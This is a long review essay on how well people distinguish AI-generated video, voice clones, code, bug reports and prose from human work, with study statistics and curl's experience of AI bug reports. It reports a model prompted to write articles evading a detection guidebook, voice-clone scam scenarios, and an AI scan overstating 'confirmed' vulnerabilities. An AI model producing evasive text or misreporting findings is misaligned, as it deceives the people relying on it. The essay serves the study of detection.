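The generated clips came from seven models released between July 2025 and March 2026. Four were commercial systems: Google's Veo 3.1, Alibaba's Wan 2.6, Kling 3.0 and Grok Imagine 1.0. The other three were models anyone can download: Alibaba's Wan 2.2, Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Lightricks' LTX 2.3.

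The paper, subtitled *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, describes viewers' 52.6% detection rate for AI videos as near chance. That goes too far, because the same viewers labelled only 24% of the real videos as AI, a d′ of about 0.8. They missed so many fakes partly because they leaned towards answering "real". With equal numbers of real and AI videos, they would be right about 64% of the time.

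The test was also artificial in some ways. Each clip was silent and five seconds long, and the researchers had removed clips with visible text or severe technical faults. Viewers might have found more mistakes in a longer video. The test included no clips of official statements from the commercial systems, because the platform's terms restricted such clips, so the results are little evidence of how well those systems could fake a politician's speech.

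Shykula and colleagues also showed viewers clips from two other recent collections. Viewers caught 74.5% of the fakes from Celeb-DF++ and 69.8% of those from DeepSpeak v2, and did about as well on the real videos as before. Assuming they again called 24% of the real videos AI, d′ was between 1.2 and 1.4. Celeb-DF++ contains face swaps and animated faces, and DeepSpeak v2 contains mostly similar manipulations, whereas the newer generators create the whole scene. Someone who has learned to look for a badly attached face will not find one in a clip where the face and the background came from the same model. Viewers may have done worse on the newer clips because they relied on this outdated cue, but those clips may also contain fewer visible mistakes of any kind.

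Viewers did worse in *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), where 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists each judged 22 clips. They correctly identified 44.5% of the AI videos and 66.9% of the real ones, for a d′ of about 0.3. With so few clips, a different selection might have noticeably changed the result. Like viewers of the larger collection, they mistook fake videos for real more often than real videos for fake. Kamali and colleagues found the opposite tendency at the start of their experiment, when visitors called 63% of images fake, but this suspicion faded after a few images.

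Deepfake detectors have a similar problem, and its causes are easier to trace because researchers know which examples the detectors were trained on. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They scored each by how often it rated a fake as more suspicious than a real video, so 50% is no better than guessing. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on Celeb-DF++, but only between 44% and 70% on the new clips. One fell from 94% to 50%, and it scored 34.5% on clips from the commercial generators, so it usually rated the real videos as more suspicious than those fakes.

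## Why do listeners take AI voices for human ones?

Most people have an idea of how a computer sounds, and for a long time it was accurate. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes how synthetic speech stopped matching it. Early systems joined short pieces of recorded speech. Their rhythm was mechanical, and listeners could often hear the joins. Statistical systems removed the joins, so listeners could no longer identify a machine by its choppy speech. But these systems averaged over many recordings, which made their voices flat. Then neural networks, starting with Google's WaveNet in 2016, learned the natural rise and fall of speech, and a lively voice stopped being good evidence that the speaker was human.

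Imitating a particular person's voice used to take many recordings of them. By 2023 a few seconds of audio could be enough, so a voice that sounded like a friend's no longer showed that the friend was speaking. Human-sounding hesitation is also easy to add, because a text-to-speech system will say "um" if someone types it.

### Sounding like someone and sounding human

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested two ways a cloned voice can deceive. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two recordings of each.

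In the identity task, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be AI. When one clip was real and the other was an AI clone of that person's voice, the typical listener answered "same person" about 80% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for clips of two people with similar voices.

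In the naturalness task, another 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which gives a d′ of about 0.7, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

A listener who answers "same person" may mean only that the two voices sound alike, so the 80% figure doesn't show that four in five clones passed as human. That resemblance may still be enough for a caller to impersonate someone over the phone.

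In the naturalness task, listeners did better with longer clips, and with answers to a question than with sentences read aloud. Six recordings got correct answers from everyone who heard them. All six were of real people, five of them speaking without a script, and they contained ums, mouth clicks and background noise. Hesitation was probably a useful cue, because the clones of unscripted speech were generated from automatic transcripts, which may have left out the ums. Participants mentioned background noise 79 times across the two tasks, but it had no significant effect on their performance.

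### Scam calls with the hesitations written in

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, gave the AI voices the same hesitations as the human ones. They scripted the openings of four scam calls, about a compromised bank account, a tax problem, a lottery win and a game-show prize, and included "uh", "um" and repeated words. Two American men recorded the scripts in a calm and an urgent tone. The researchers then used Play.ht, a commercial voice generator, to produce the same words in two of its stock male voices. Twenty-two Americans listened to 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, half of them AI, and labelled each one "AI", "human" or "uncertain".

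The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. For two of these eleven clips, fewer than half the listeners gave the most common answer.

The human and AI voices read the same fillers, so an "um" could not distinguish them, but listeners relied on such cues anyway. Of the 315 excerpts the researchers coded from listeners' explanations, 112 concerned fillers, pauses, stutters, breathing and similar interruptions. One listener wrote, "He faltered in the speech at least once." Bhatti and colleagues call this the imperfection heuristic, which is the spoken equivalent of trusting a chat partner who makes typos.

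The filler heuristic can't explain all the mistakes, because a listener who relied only on it would have called all 16 clips human. Listeners also judged by tone, taking expressive voices for human and flat ones for AI. One took a real man's recording for AI because it was "monotone and too flawless". The men were reading someone else's words aloud, a kind of speech that Barrington and colleagues' listeners also found harder to judge. Another listener said a clip sounded "put together rather than recorded in one go", which is a fair description of how speech synthesis worked decades ago.

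Some listeners explained what they thought AI could do. One called a clip "too genuine" to be AI. Another was sure a bank had generated the voice for customer service, a belief about how common AI is rather than how good it is. A third suspected somebody might add breathing and background noise to AI speech to trick people. The same listener had cited a speaker's faltering as a cue, so knowing that a cue can be faked may not stop someone from using it.

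The study is very small, and much of its most striking result comes from one pair of voices. Listeners mostly judged the AI voice called Michael to be human in all four of its clips, but they did not do so for any clip of the real man who read the same scripts, though one was a tie. The other AI voice and the other man each had two clips mostly judged human and two mostly judged AI. Listeners may have been reacting to one man's wooden delivery as much as to the quality of AI speech.

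Bhatti and colleagues conclude from an accuracy of 37.5% that listeners did worse than guessing, but they also report a d′ of about zero, which normally goes with 50% accuracy. The two figures can be compatible because "uncertain" counted as a wrong answer. If a quarter of the answers had been "uncertain" and the rest had been guesses that were right half the time, accuracy would have been exactly 37.5%.

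The clip-by-clip results imply fewer uncertain answers than that, between 11% and 21%. Listeners who chose a side were therefore right about 42% to 47% of the time, which is close to guessing, perhaps a little worse, but much less striking than 37.5%. Cybersecurity training made little difference. The 41% of listeners with some training misjudged 9.6 clips on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

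### Generic voices are easier to spot than clones

Play.ht's stock voices do not imitate anyone in particular. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared generic voices like these with clones. They used ElevenLabs to make 40 of each, and added recordings of the 40 real people behind the clones. In October 2024, three groups of 50 British residents judged whether each voice was human. One group heard real and generic voices, one heard real voices and clones, and one heard all three. The figures show how often they answered "human":

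| Voice | Real and generic voices | Real voices and clones | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 81% | 62% | 72% |
| Generic AI | 41% | not included | 39% |
| Clone | not included | 58% | 70% |

Listeners who heard only real and generic voices had a d′ of 1.3. Those who heard only real voices and clones had a d′ of 0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference is probably because a clone copies the peculiarities of a real speaker. The generic voices and the clones came from the same company at the same time, so someone familiar with the latest generic voice-overs could have had an up-to-date idea of AI speech and still been wrong about clones.

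Every group heard the same real recordings, but listeners accepted 81% of them as human in one group and only 62% in another. Lavan and colleagues suggest that real voices sound more human next to obviously artificial ones, and that convincing clones make people doubt their own judgment.

Listeners took the cloned voices for human ones even though Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from every clip. The imperfection heuristic, by which listeners treat such flaws as signs of a human speaker, therefore can't explain the result. The editing may also have made the real voices harder to recognise as human.

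Listeners can trust a voice that doesn't pass as human. Before they learned that any of the voices were AI, listeners rated the generic AI voices slightly more trustworthy than the human ones, at 57.9 against 53.8 out of 100. They later identified most of those generic voices as artificial.

### Accents and rough voices

In a study by Lavan and colleagues, British listeners were more likely to judge a voice human if it had a British accent than an American one, perhaps because that accent was more familiar. This tendency had no consistent connection with whether the voice was AI.

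Cloning can also change an accent. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, used three commercial systems to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. The 67 native speakers who rated the results thought the clones of accented speakers sounded less like the originals than the clones of standard speakers did. They also found clones easier to understand than the real recordings, especially when the speaker had a heavy accent. The systems had probably weakened the accents.

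Although Yang and colleagues did not ask anyone to detect AI, their result suggests that a relative might notice that a familiar accent had faded, while a stranger, with nothing to compare the voice with, would just hear clear speech.

The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026) describes experiments with clones of six healthy speakers and six with dysphonia, a disorder that makes the voice rough, strained or breathy. Listeners found it hard to pick out the clones of healthy voices but did better with the disordered ones, apparently because the AI had smoothed out the roughness. For disordered voices, then, the belief that machines sound too clean was still partly correct. The experiments used only 12 speakers and one cloning system, so it is hard to say how widely this holds.

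### Conversations that still sounded artificial

The AI voices discussed so far were all reading a prepared text. Systems that hold a spoken conversation were much less convincing in 2025. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), volunteers talked with nine such systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 397 people listened to recordings of these and other conversations. By September 2025, the listeners had judged the systems human only 7% to 31% of the time. They judged real people human in 87% of English conversations and 70% of Chinese ones.

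The systems made sense and remembered what the other speaker had said, but their speech lacked fillers, audible breath, varied rhythm and convincing emotion. They were also too agreeable, and might call a plan to spend five days in Korea a "fantastic choice". Listeners who expected AI to sound smooth, polite and emotionally flat were right about these systems.

Li and colleagues also had speech generators read out conversations, some adapted from real human ones and some written by GPT-4o. Listeners recognised 64% of these as AI, compared with 84% of the conversations with live systems, so modern voices were harder to detect when they read from a script. The imperfection heuristic fails when the script includes imperfections, but it could still work on an assistant that doesn't hesitate.

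Experience with AI seemed to help. The people most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Younger listeners also did better, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

### What changes on a real call

Most of these experiments asked listeners to decide whether a voice was AI, so they knew it might be. Someone who answers the phone gets no such prompt. Barrington and colleagues point out that people may pay less attention to a voice outside the laboratory and be easier to fool.

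People answering real calls would almost certainly be less suspicious than listeners in the naturalness task, who wrongly called a third of the real voices AI. Nobody could treat a third of their callers as fake. Suppose a listener could tell real voices from clones equally well (the same d′) but suspected only 5% of real callers. On the usual signal detection model, that listener would catch about 18% of clones instead of 61%.

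People can be reluctant to call speech artificial even when they are looking for it. In December 2025, *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) asked 47 Americans to listen to 20 clips and mark any parts that sounded fake. They marked 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech and 3.6% of the authentic speech, for a d′ of about 0.4. The 8.3% understates how much synthetic speech they noticed, because listeners could mark a whole stretch or flag a single moment, and a flag counted for only about half a second of a clip lasting more than ten seconds. Someone who flagged a synthetic clip once to mean that all of it was fake would have appeared to miss nearly all of it.

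These listeners also rated the synthetic clips lower for qualities such as expressiveness, so they evidently heard some difference but did not mark it. Erscoi and Kinnunen think many people may still believe that AI is "not quite there yet", but did not measure that belief.

Distraction may matter less than one would expect. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) had 30 people judge whether newsreaders' voices were real or cloned while doing an easy memory task. The task did not generally reduce accuracy, and people did better when related news footage played alongside the voice. But a caller who says your account will close within the hour is much more distracting than an easy memory task.

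Knowing the speaker doesn't reliably protect listeners either. Gohsen and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier listening studies, five of which found that listeners were 60% to 80% accurate. In one of the others, participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it as fake only 37% of the time.

Unlike someone hearing a recorded clip, a listener on a real call can talk back. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking open-ended questions to keep the caller talking, since people judged longer and unscripted speech more accurately. Interrupting might also help. Li and colleagues left out many human conversations with interruptions because AI systems often couldn't imitate them, and they evened out the pauses between speakers. Their listeners therefore had fewer cues than someone talking live with the same systems would have had.

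Asking questions is less useful against voice conversion, which Sun and colleagues describe as changing one speaker's voice into another's while keeping the words. Because a person does the talking, the hesitations can be real and the answers can make sense. A good reply to an unexpected question might then show that a human was on the line, but not that it was the person whose voice the listener recognised.

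## Can programmers tell AI code from human code?

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, a test with no equivalent for photographs or voices. But running it doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it. Programmers have to judge that from cues, and in a 2023 experiment the cues didn't help them.

In *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024) asked developers with three to five years of experience whether ChatGPT or a human had written each of 20 short functions. Ten came from open-source projects, and ChatGPT had written the other ten from descriptions of what real functions do. The researchers removed all comments from the code. The 21 people who judged Python code were right 50% of the time, and the 23 who judged Java code, 49.75%.

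The developers mistook 58.86% of the ChatGPT functions for human work and 41.59% of the human functions for AI work. They answered "ChatGPT" about 41% of the time regardless of who wrote the code, so they could not tell the two apart (d′ of about zero) and leaned slightly towards answering "human".

Thirty-one participants explained their answers. They mentioned coding style 18 times, the logic of the code 15 times and intuition five times. One thought ChatGPT used longer variable names than people do. Another thought it followed naming conventions strictly and rarely wrote very long lines. Several believed that ChatGPT's functions did simpler things.

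These beliefs had some basis. One pair in the researchers' collection has two functions that rotate a point. The human called the function "rotate" and wrote out the formula for converting degrees to radians. ChatGPT called it "rotate_coordinate", used Python's built-in conversion and declared the type of every input. Anyone who expected AI code to be tidier would have got that pair right. But plenty of people write tidy code, so tidiness may not help much in judging a single function.

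Outdated views of AI capability are unlikely to explain these errors. ChatGPT was only five months old at the time, and the functions came from the version then available, gpt-3.5-turbo. Removing the comments may have mattered more, because ChatGPT tended to add explanations even when told not to, and these could have helped programmers recognize its code.

That model is now very old, and the test used only ten functions from each source in each language. Controlled tests of people judging newer models' code seem rare, as do tests of reviewers judging contributions from AI agents.

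### Why code hides its author

*ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024) trained programs to separate human code from ChatGPT-3.5's, and one whose decisions people could inspect reached almost 90% accuracy. Programmers often run their code through a formatter, which makes spacing and line breaks uniform, but doing this to all the code lowered accuracy only slightly. So code from that generation of models did differ from human code in ways software could detect, and the developers in Xu and colleagues' test may have missed those differences.

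Shared conventions and repeated editing hide a programmer's individual style more than a formatter does. The curl project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, bans lines longer than 80 characters and checks most of its style rules automatically. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, reported in a May 2026 post, which appears on his blog alongside *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), that the current code is the work of 573 people, who have written and rewritten the average line 4.14 times. It would be hard to find one person's style in that code, even if no one had used AI to write it.

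Professional code also increasingly mixes human and AI lines, so a file may have no single author. In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) imitated this by having AI models replace parts of real Python files, then tested two detectors on the results. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of flagged code that is AI-made with the share of AI code that is flagged. A perfect score is 1. The better detector scored 0.56 on single lines and 0.48 on blocks of consecutive lines by the same author. For comparison, if AI had written half the lines, a detector that flagged every line would score 0.67.

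### Teachers and student code

Teachers have more evidence than the developers in the experiment because they know the student and what the course has covered. *Editrail* (2026) asked programming instructors how students misused AI. Some were suspicious of code that was unusually advanced or didn't fit the course, and one said AI code was often "too beautiful and concise" compared with students' own. The study did not measure how often such suspicions were right. They can be wrong because good students also write concise code, and they can miss AI use because students can ask for clumsier code.

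Mistakes are no more reliable as a cue. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) cites earlier research in which ChatGPT sometimes called methods that did not exist, which is an obvious warning sign. But a student who runs the program will probably find and fix the error before submitting it. Ordinary plagiarism checkers don't help either, because they look for matches with other people's code, and a new AI solution may not match any of it.

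Another approach is to compare a submission with the student's earlier work. Programs that do this have identified hundreds of authors with over 90% accuracy, but nearly all of those results used entries to Google Code Jam, a programming contest. *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (2026) found that such results do not carry over to students' coursework. In *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education*, Horváth (2026) argues that this is because contest programmers reuse their own templates, which makes them easy to recognise, whereas students all solve the same assignments while their habits are still changing. Horváth found that the recorded history of a student's changes could add information when the finished code gave little evidence of who wrote it. He thinks such models should only help a teacher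 decide, and should not count as proof.

Teachers can also question students about the code they submit. Some instructors in *Editrail* had assistants do this briefly. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI system that questions whole classes and separately checks coding style. In one case, the style check found strong signs of AI, with the same pattern repeated across four files and no traces of development. The student then scored 92 in the oral exam, and the system recorded that the student had written the code. Another student could not explain the "break" statement that ended a loop in their own script, insisted that the loop kept running, and finally admitted that they had not written that line.

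The score of 92 shows that the first student understood the code. It doesn't prove that the student wrote it, because a student could get code from an AI and study it thoroughly before the exam. Evidence of understanding may be enough for many teachers, since the instructors in *Editrail* cared most about whether students had skipped the learning.

### What curl's maintainers learned from AI bug reports

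Stenberg has written about AI-assisted reports to curl since January 2024, so his posts show what an expert believed at each stage. The reports are prose about code, sent by outsiders who think they have found a security flaw, and somebody on the team has to read and check each one.

In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described how AI had made bad security reports harder to recognise and slower to discard. On 28 December 2023, a user reported that part of curl could write past the end of its allotted memory. The report was in good English, proposed a fix and looked better than the average first report. Nineteen minutes later, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the flaw. He asked the user questions, got invented answers and closed the report that afternoon.

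A detailed, well-organised report used to mean that its sender had put in some work, but AI had made such reports easy to produce. Stenberg still didn't think signs of AI were enough to reject a report, because people with poor English might use AI to describe a real flaw. He also expected that AI tools would one day find real problems.

In May 2025, Stenberg said that curl had still not received a single valid report made with AI help. The project began asking reporters whether they had used AI and banning those who sent what he called "AI slop", a policy he discussed in Open Source Security's *Curl vs AI* (2025). *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) reported in July that slop made up about a fifth of submissions and that only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The team also received what Stenberg called "human slop", equally bad reports that they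 could not immediately identify as AI-made, though they often suspected it.

The first good report came on 11 August from Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to look for security flaws. Stenberg wrote in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) that the exchange "felt very human" and that he didn't know how much of the work AI had done. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, mostly found with the AI tool ZeroPath, and the project made about 50 fixes from it. Bad reports kept coming too. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of September 19, 2025 mentions several very accurate reports in the same week as two whose demonstration code did not use curl.

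In his email of October 17, 2025, he wrote that the team had worked through 809 possible problems from ZeroPath and another AI company, Aisle. About 15% of them, or roughly 120, were real and had been fixed. In his email of December 13, 2025, he reported that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication, though two of that week's six reports were still slop.

An AI-assisted report could therefore be among the best or the worst that curl received. The worthless ones took up so much time that the project stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities had fallen from over 15% to under 5%. In a talk covered by LWN, a Linux news site, he said it had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

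The reports then improved, starting around March 2026 according to Stenberg. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and their quality was higher than ever. Better AI tools were probably only part of the reason, since ending the payments may also have driven away people who sent in guesses for money.

AI could still be too confident. That month, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to scan curl, and it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted only one, of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing, although he thought AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than older software. In September, Anthropic's new scanning service found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years, which could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its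 own code on a user's machine. Stenberg's verdict on the May scan could be fair and still be a poor guide to what AI could do by September.

By autumn, Stenberg said that slop was practically gone and that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of recent reports. If every report involves AI, signs of AI use can't separate the good ones from the bad. The project now struggled with the number of accurate reports, and from 26 October it asked people to submit the less serious ones publicly so that others could help.

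Stenberg also complained that many people still thought curl was overwhelmed by reports of flaws that AI had invented. This is an example of capability lag, and his own posts from 2024 and 2025 probably helped cause it. He had kept up better than people who only read about the reports, because his team checked each one against the code and soon learned whether it was true.

### When it matters who wrote the code

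Mistaking AI code for human code, or the reverse, does little harm if the code only has to work and there are good tests to check it. When outsiders propose changes to curl's code, about 200 automated jobs check them before a maintainer has to look at them. In January 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that poor AI-made changes had not been a problem for the project, even though poor AI-made bug reports had overwhelmed it. The maintainers could automate much of the checking for changes but not for bug reports.

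However, tests only find the problems they trigger. The flaws that AI tools found in 2025 included a memory leak in curl that its tests and human reviewers had missed for over a decade. It looked easy to spot afterwards. Somebody still has to read code carefully, and a mistaken belief about its author could affect how carefully they do it.

Regardless of the code's quality, authorship also matters when people give grades, assign credit or decide who is responsible for a mistake. For example, a student can submit a program that passes every test and get a grade for work they did not do.

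Xu and colleagues suggest that reviewers give priority to code that AI probably wrote. Developers like those in their experiment could not do this by eye. They would pick out 41% of the AI code and 42% of the human code for closer reading, which is no better than choosing at random.

There is little evidence that people review code differently depending on who they think wrote it. Curl's experience is anecdotal and concerns bug reports, not code. In 2025, the project's policy was to ask more questions of anyone who admitted using AI. Another developer told Stenberg online that after wasting a lot of time on AI-written bug reports, their brain now skipped over anything that looked like one, which they admitted "isn't always the right thing to do". Believing that AI was involved therefore led curl to examine reports more closely, but made this developer less careful. An experiment could measure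 the effect on code by giving reviewers identical changes, some labelled as a colleague's work and some as an AI's, and counting how many planted bugs they found.

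## Are outdated beliefs the cause of these errors?

People may mistake AI output for human work because their beliefs about AI are outdated, because nothing in the output lets them tell the difference, or because they assume by default that a person made it.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors. If outdated beliefs cause the errors, people should mainly misjudge outputs with a feature they think AI lacks, such as slang, and people who know current systems should make fewer mistakes. If nothing in the outputs distinguishes AI from human work, everyone should perform at about chance, regardless of what they know. If people assume a human source by default, they should make fewer errors when asked whether AI was involved.

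More than one explanation can apply to the same person. A reader who never considers that AI might be involved will miss even an obvious sign of it. If the reader does consider it, an outdated belief can still lead them to misread the sign.

### Is there a signal to find?

A better reader, or a computer, might recognise AI text that a study's readers miss. Loth and colleagues therefore went too far when they concluded from their readers' failure that machine-written news is indistinguishable from human writing.

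*Beyond pass or fail* distinguished between the signs of AI authorship in a text and how readers interpret the text. The researchers collected correct answers to questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. They paired each AI answer with a human one and asked people which was which. They also trained simple statistical models to sort the same pairs, using 12 features such as length, punctuation and typos.

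The statistical models were right about 98% of the time when the AI answers came from GPT-4 and 92.5% when they came from GPT-5, so the newer model's answers still contained plenty of signal. People's performance fell much further, with d′ dropping from 1.36 to 0.77 when they had to find the AI answer and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to find the human one. GPT-5 had a d′ of about 2 on the same task. A missing signal therefore can't explain most of the human errors here. It may explain more errors when a model is told to imitate a person, but this experiment didn't include that instruction.

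The researchers also identified which features influenced people's judgments. GPT-4's answers were longer than human ones, and people had correctly treated length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were not longer than human ones, but people still gave length substantial weight and made little use of punctuation and typos, which would have helped them. Frequent chatbot users didn't make this mistake when looking for the AI answer, but they did no better than others when looking for the human one.

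This looks like an outdated cue, and the researchers suggest that people relied on habits formed with earlier models. But they didn't ask participants where they got the idea that AI is long-winded, and someone whose chatbot gives long answers today could make the same mistake. Length is also easier to notice than punctuation density, so people might have struggled with GPT-5 even if they had known what to look for.

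### Frequent users who were almost never wrong

The best evidence that knowledge of AI prevents errors comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers hired nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles and say whether a person or AI had written each one. The human articles came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each one, an AI model wrote a counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length.

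Four of the nine participants never used language models or used them only for things other than writing. On the first 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, these four caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 0.1. The other five often used AI for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting. They caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%, for a d′ of about 3.2. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were wrong. The four were nearly as confident as the frequent users, at 4.0 against 4.4 on a five-point scale.

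The frequent users then read another 240 articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some by o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five users was wrong only once, on an o1-pro article that most of them judged to be human-written.

The sample was very small, at nine people, and was not random. Russell and colleagues started with five freelancers of varied backgrounds, one of whom edited AI text every day and scored almost perfectly. They then looked for four more people with experience like that person's, and all four did about as well on the same articles. This is better evidence than picking out five high scorers afterwards, because the paper describes choosing the new recruits by their experience. If experience made no difference, the four new recruits would outscore all four non-experts only about once in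 70 times.

The comparison still can't show that experience with AI was the cause. People who edit and write for a living may read more carefully, and might have done well even if they had never used a chatbot. Also, all the articles came from 2024 models, which are now old.

Another problem with treating this as evidence about outdated beliefs is that the non-experts also lacked the frequent users' knowledge of what AI text looks like. The non-experts did hold at least one outdated belief, that people were more likely than AI to write grammatically, although the human articles contained more mistakes. But learning that AI writes good grammar would only have stopped them from misreading that cue. The frequent users had also learned that models overuse words such as "testament" and "crucial" and write quotations that all sound alike. One had noticed the names models often give people: 63%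 of the GPT-4o articles mentioned an Emily or a Sarah.

A person could have an up-to-date idea of what AI can do and know none of this. The study shows that some people can find the signal, which is strong evidence that it was there. But it doesn't show that the other four failed because their beliefs were outdated.

### The reader who trusted informality

Annotator 3, one of the five frequent users, is a clearer case of relying on an outdated cue. This reader caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in each of the first three sets, but only five of the 30 (16.7%) that o1-pro wrote for the next set.

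This seems to have happened because o1-pro wrote less formally than the earlier models. Annotator 3 took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer. Two-thirds of the annotator's explanations for the o1-pro set mentioned formality, compared with none for the previous two sets.

For the last set, Russell and colleagues paid the five readers to list the clues they looked for, turned the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone using the guidebook. Annotator 3 caught none of the 30 AI-written articles, and the only article this reader called AI was written by a person.

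The only explanation left for Annotator 3's mistakes is reliance on a cue that had worked and then failed when the model changed. The articles contained detectable signs of AI, because the other four frequent users caught at least 90% of the plain o1-pro articles and at least 87% of the ones written to evade detection. Annotator 3 also hadn't simply assumed a human source, since the task was to look for AI.

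Annotator 3 used AI regularly and was still fooled by a brand-new model. This is only one reader, but it suggests that frequent use may not keep people up to date. Another of the five, Annotator 2, had a milder problem with Claude, catching 80% of its articles and wrongly flagging 30% of the human ones in that set. Annotator 2 relied heavily on particular words and had no experience of Claude, which overuses different ones. The words this reader looked for were typical of another company's models rather than out of date.

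### Reasoning ability and beliefs about grammar

Larger studies give less support to the idea that experience protects people. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) looked for traits that make some people better at detecting AI text. They had 194 Americans aged 18 to 34 judge 96 news posts of roughly 50 words, half written by people and half by ChatGPT 3.5. Participants were right 57% of the time, with an average d′ of 0.40. The best tenth were right more than 70% of the time, and all had a d′ above 1, so even these short texts contained some evidence of their source.

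Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was the trait that best predicted d′. The researchers measured it with nine visual puzzles and estimated that someone who solved all nine would have a d′ about 0.27 higher than someone who solved six. Empathy made no difference. This suggests that some people detect AI text better because they are better at finding patterns, whatever they believe about AI.

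People who used their smartphones and social media more were more likely to mistake AI posts for human ones. Chein and colleagues suspect that heavy users have grown so used to AI text that they no longer notice the signs. But the link between phone use and d′, the measure of how well people told the two apart, was not statistically significant (p = .083), so heavy users may just have been more inclined to answer "human". The study also didn't measure experience with AI itself. Seeing unlabelled AI posts in a feed teaches people little about what AI can do, because they never find out which posts were AI-written.

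Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, did ask about both AI use and beliefs. In early 2025, they showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each with the real continuation of a text and one by GPT-4o. A randomly chosen group learned after each pair whether they had told the two passages apart correctly. The others learned their score only at the end.

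Before starting, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, including that it produces grammatically correct texts. In the group without feedback, each extra point of agreement with that statement was associated with 26% higher odds of a right answer. This is what the outdated-belief explanation predicts, since poor grammar was typical of much older systems. The more general belief that AI can write as well as people did not predict accuracy, and neither did frequent use of AI.

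The group with feedback got 65.1% of the pairs right, and the group without got 55.4%. In the feedback group, the belief about grammar no longer mattered, apparently because people had found better cues. Without feedback, people were wrong most often when they felt surest. Several were consistently wrong, so, like the poetry readers, they must have noticed a real difference and misread it.

Milička and colleagues didn't ask about beliefs again after giving feedback, so it isn't clear what the feedback changed. People may have given up a false idea about AI, or they may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's Czech without thinking about its abilities. Feedback also doesn't always work, since Jakesch and colleagues' readers received it and were still guessing.

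### Readers who never think of AI

All these studies asked people to look for AI. Nobody asks them to in everyday life, and Zhu and Molnar found that readers of the emails from "Alex" seemed not to consider AI unless somebody mentioned it.

The researchers repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 new participants, bringing the total to just over 1,300. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that the new messages included a post about an internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile. Again, readers who knew nothing about the source assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer.

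Molnar explained in The Conversation that, as long as nobody mentioned AI, people who used it at least every other day formed much the same impressions as people who never used it. If outdated beliefs were the reason, the frequent users should have been more suspicious. In the first experiment, people's ratings of their own AI expertise were also unrelated to what they thought of the sender. Someone who writes messages with ChatGPT knows that it can write messages, so ignorance of AI's abilities can't explain why they weren't more suspicious.

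A conference abstract, *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), reports a similar result for public health messages. The study's 1,500 participants did not suspect AI use in professional-quality messages unless someone disclosed it.

When Zhu and Molnar raised the possibility that Alex had used AI, ratings of Alex fell, as the default assumption predicts, but only slightly. The researchers suggest that people may give senders the benefit of the doubt because a false accusation would be worse than being too trusting, or because they don't like to think that their friends use chatbots. Neither reason would involve a mistaken belief about what AI can do.

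In these experiments, the researchers inferred the lack of suspicion from how readers rated the sender, and never asked readers who had written the message. The messages were also imaginary, and someone choosing a real nanny might have been more careful.

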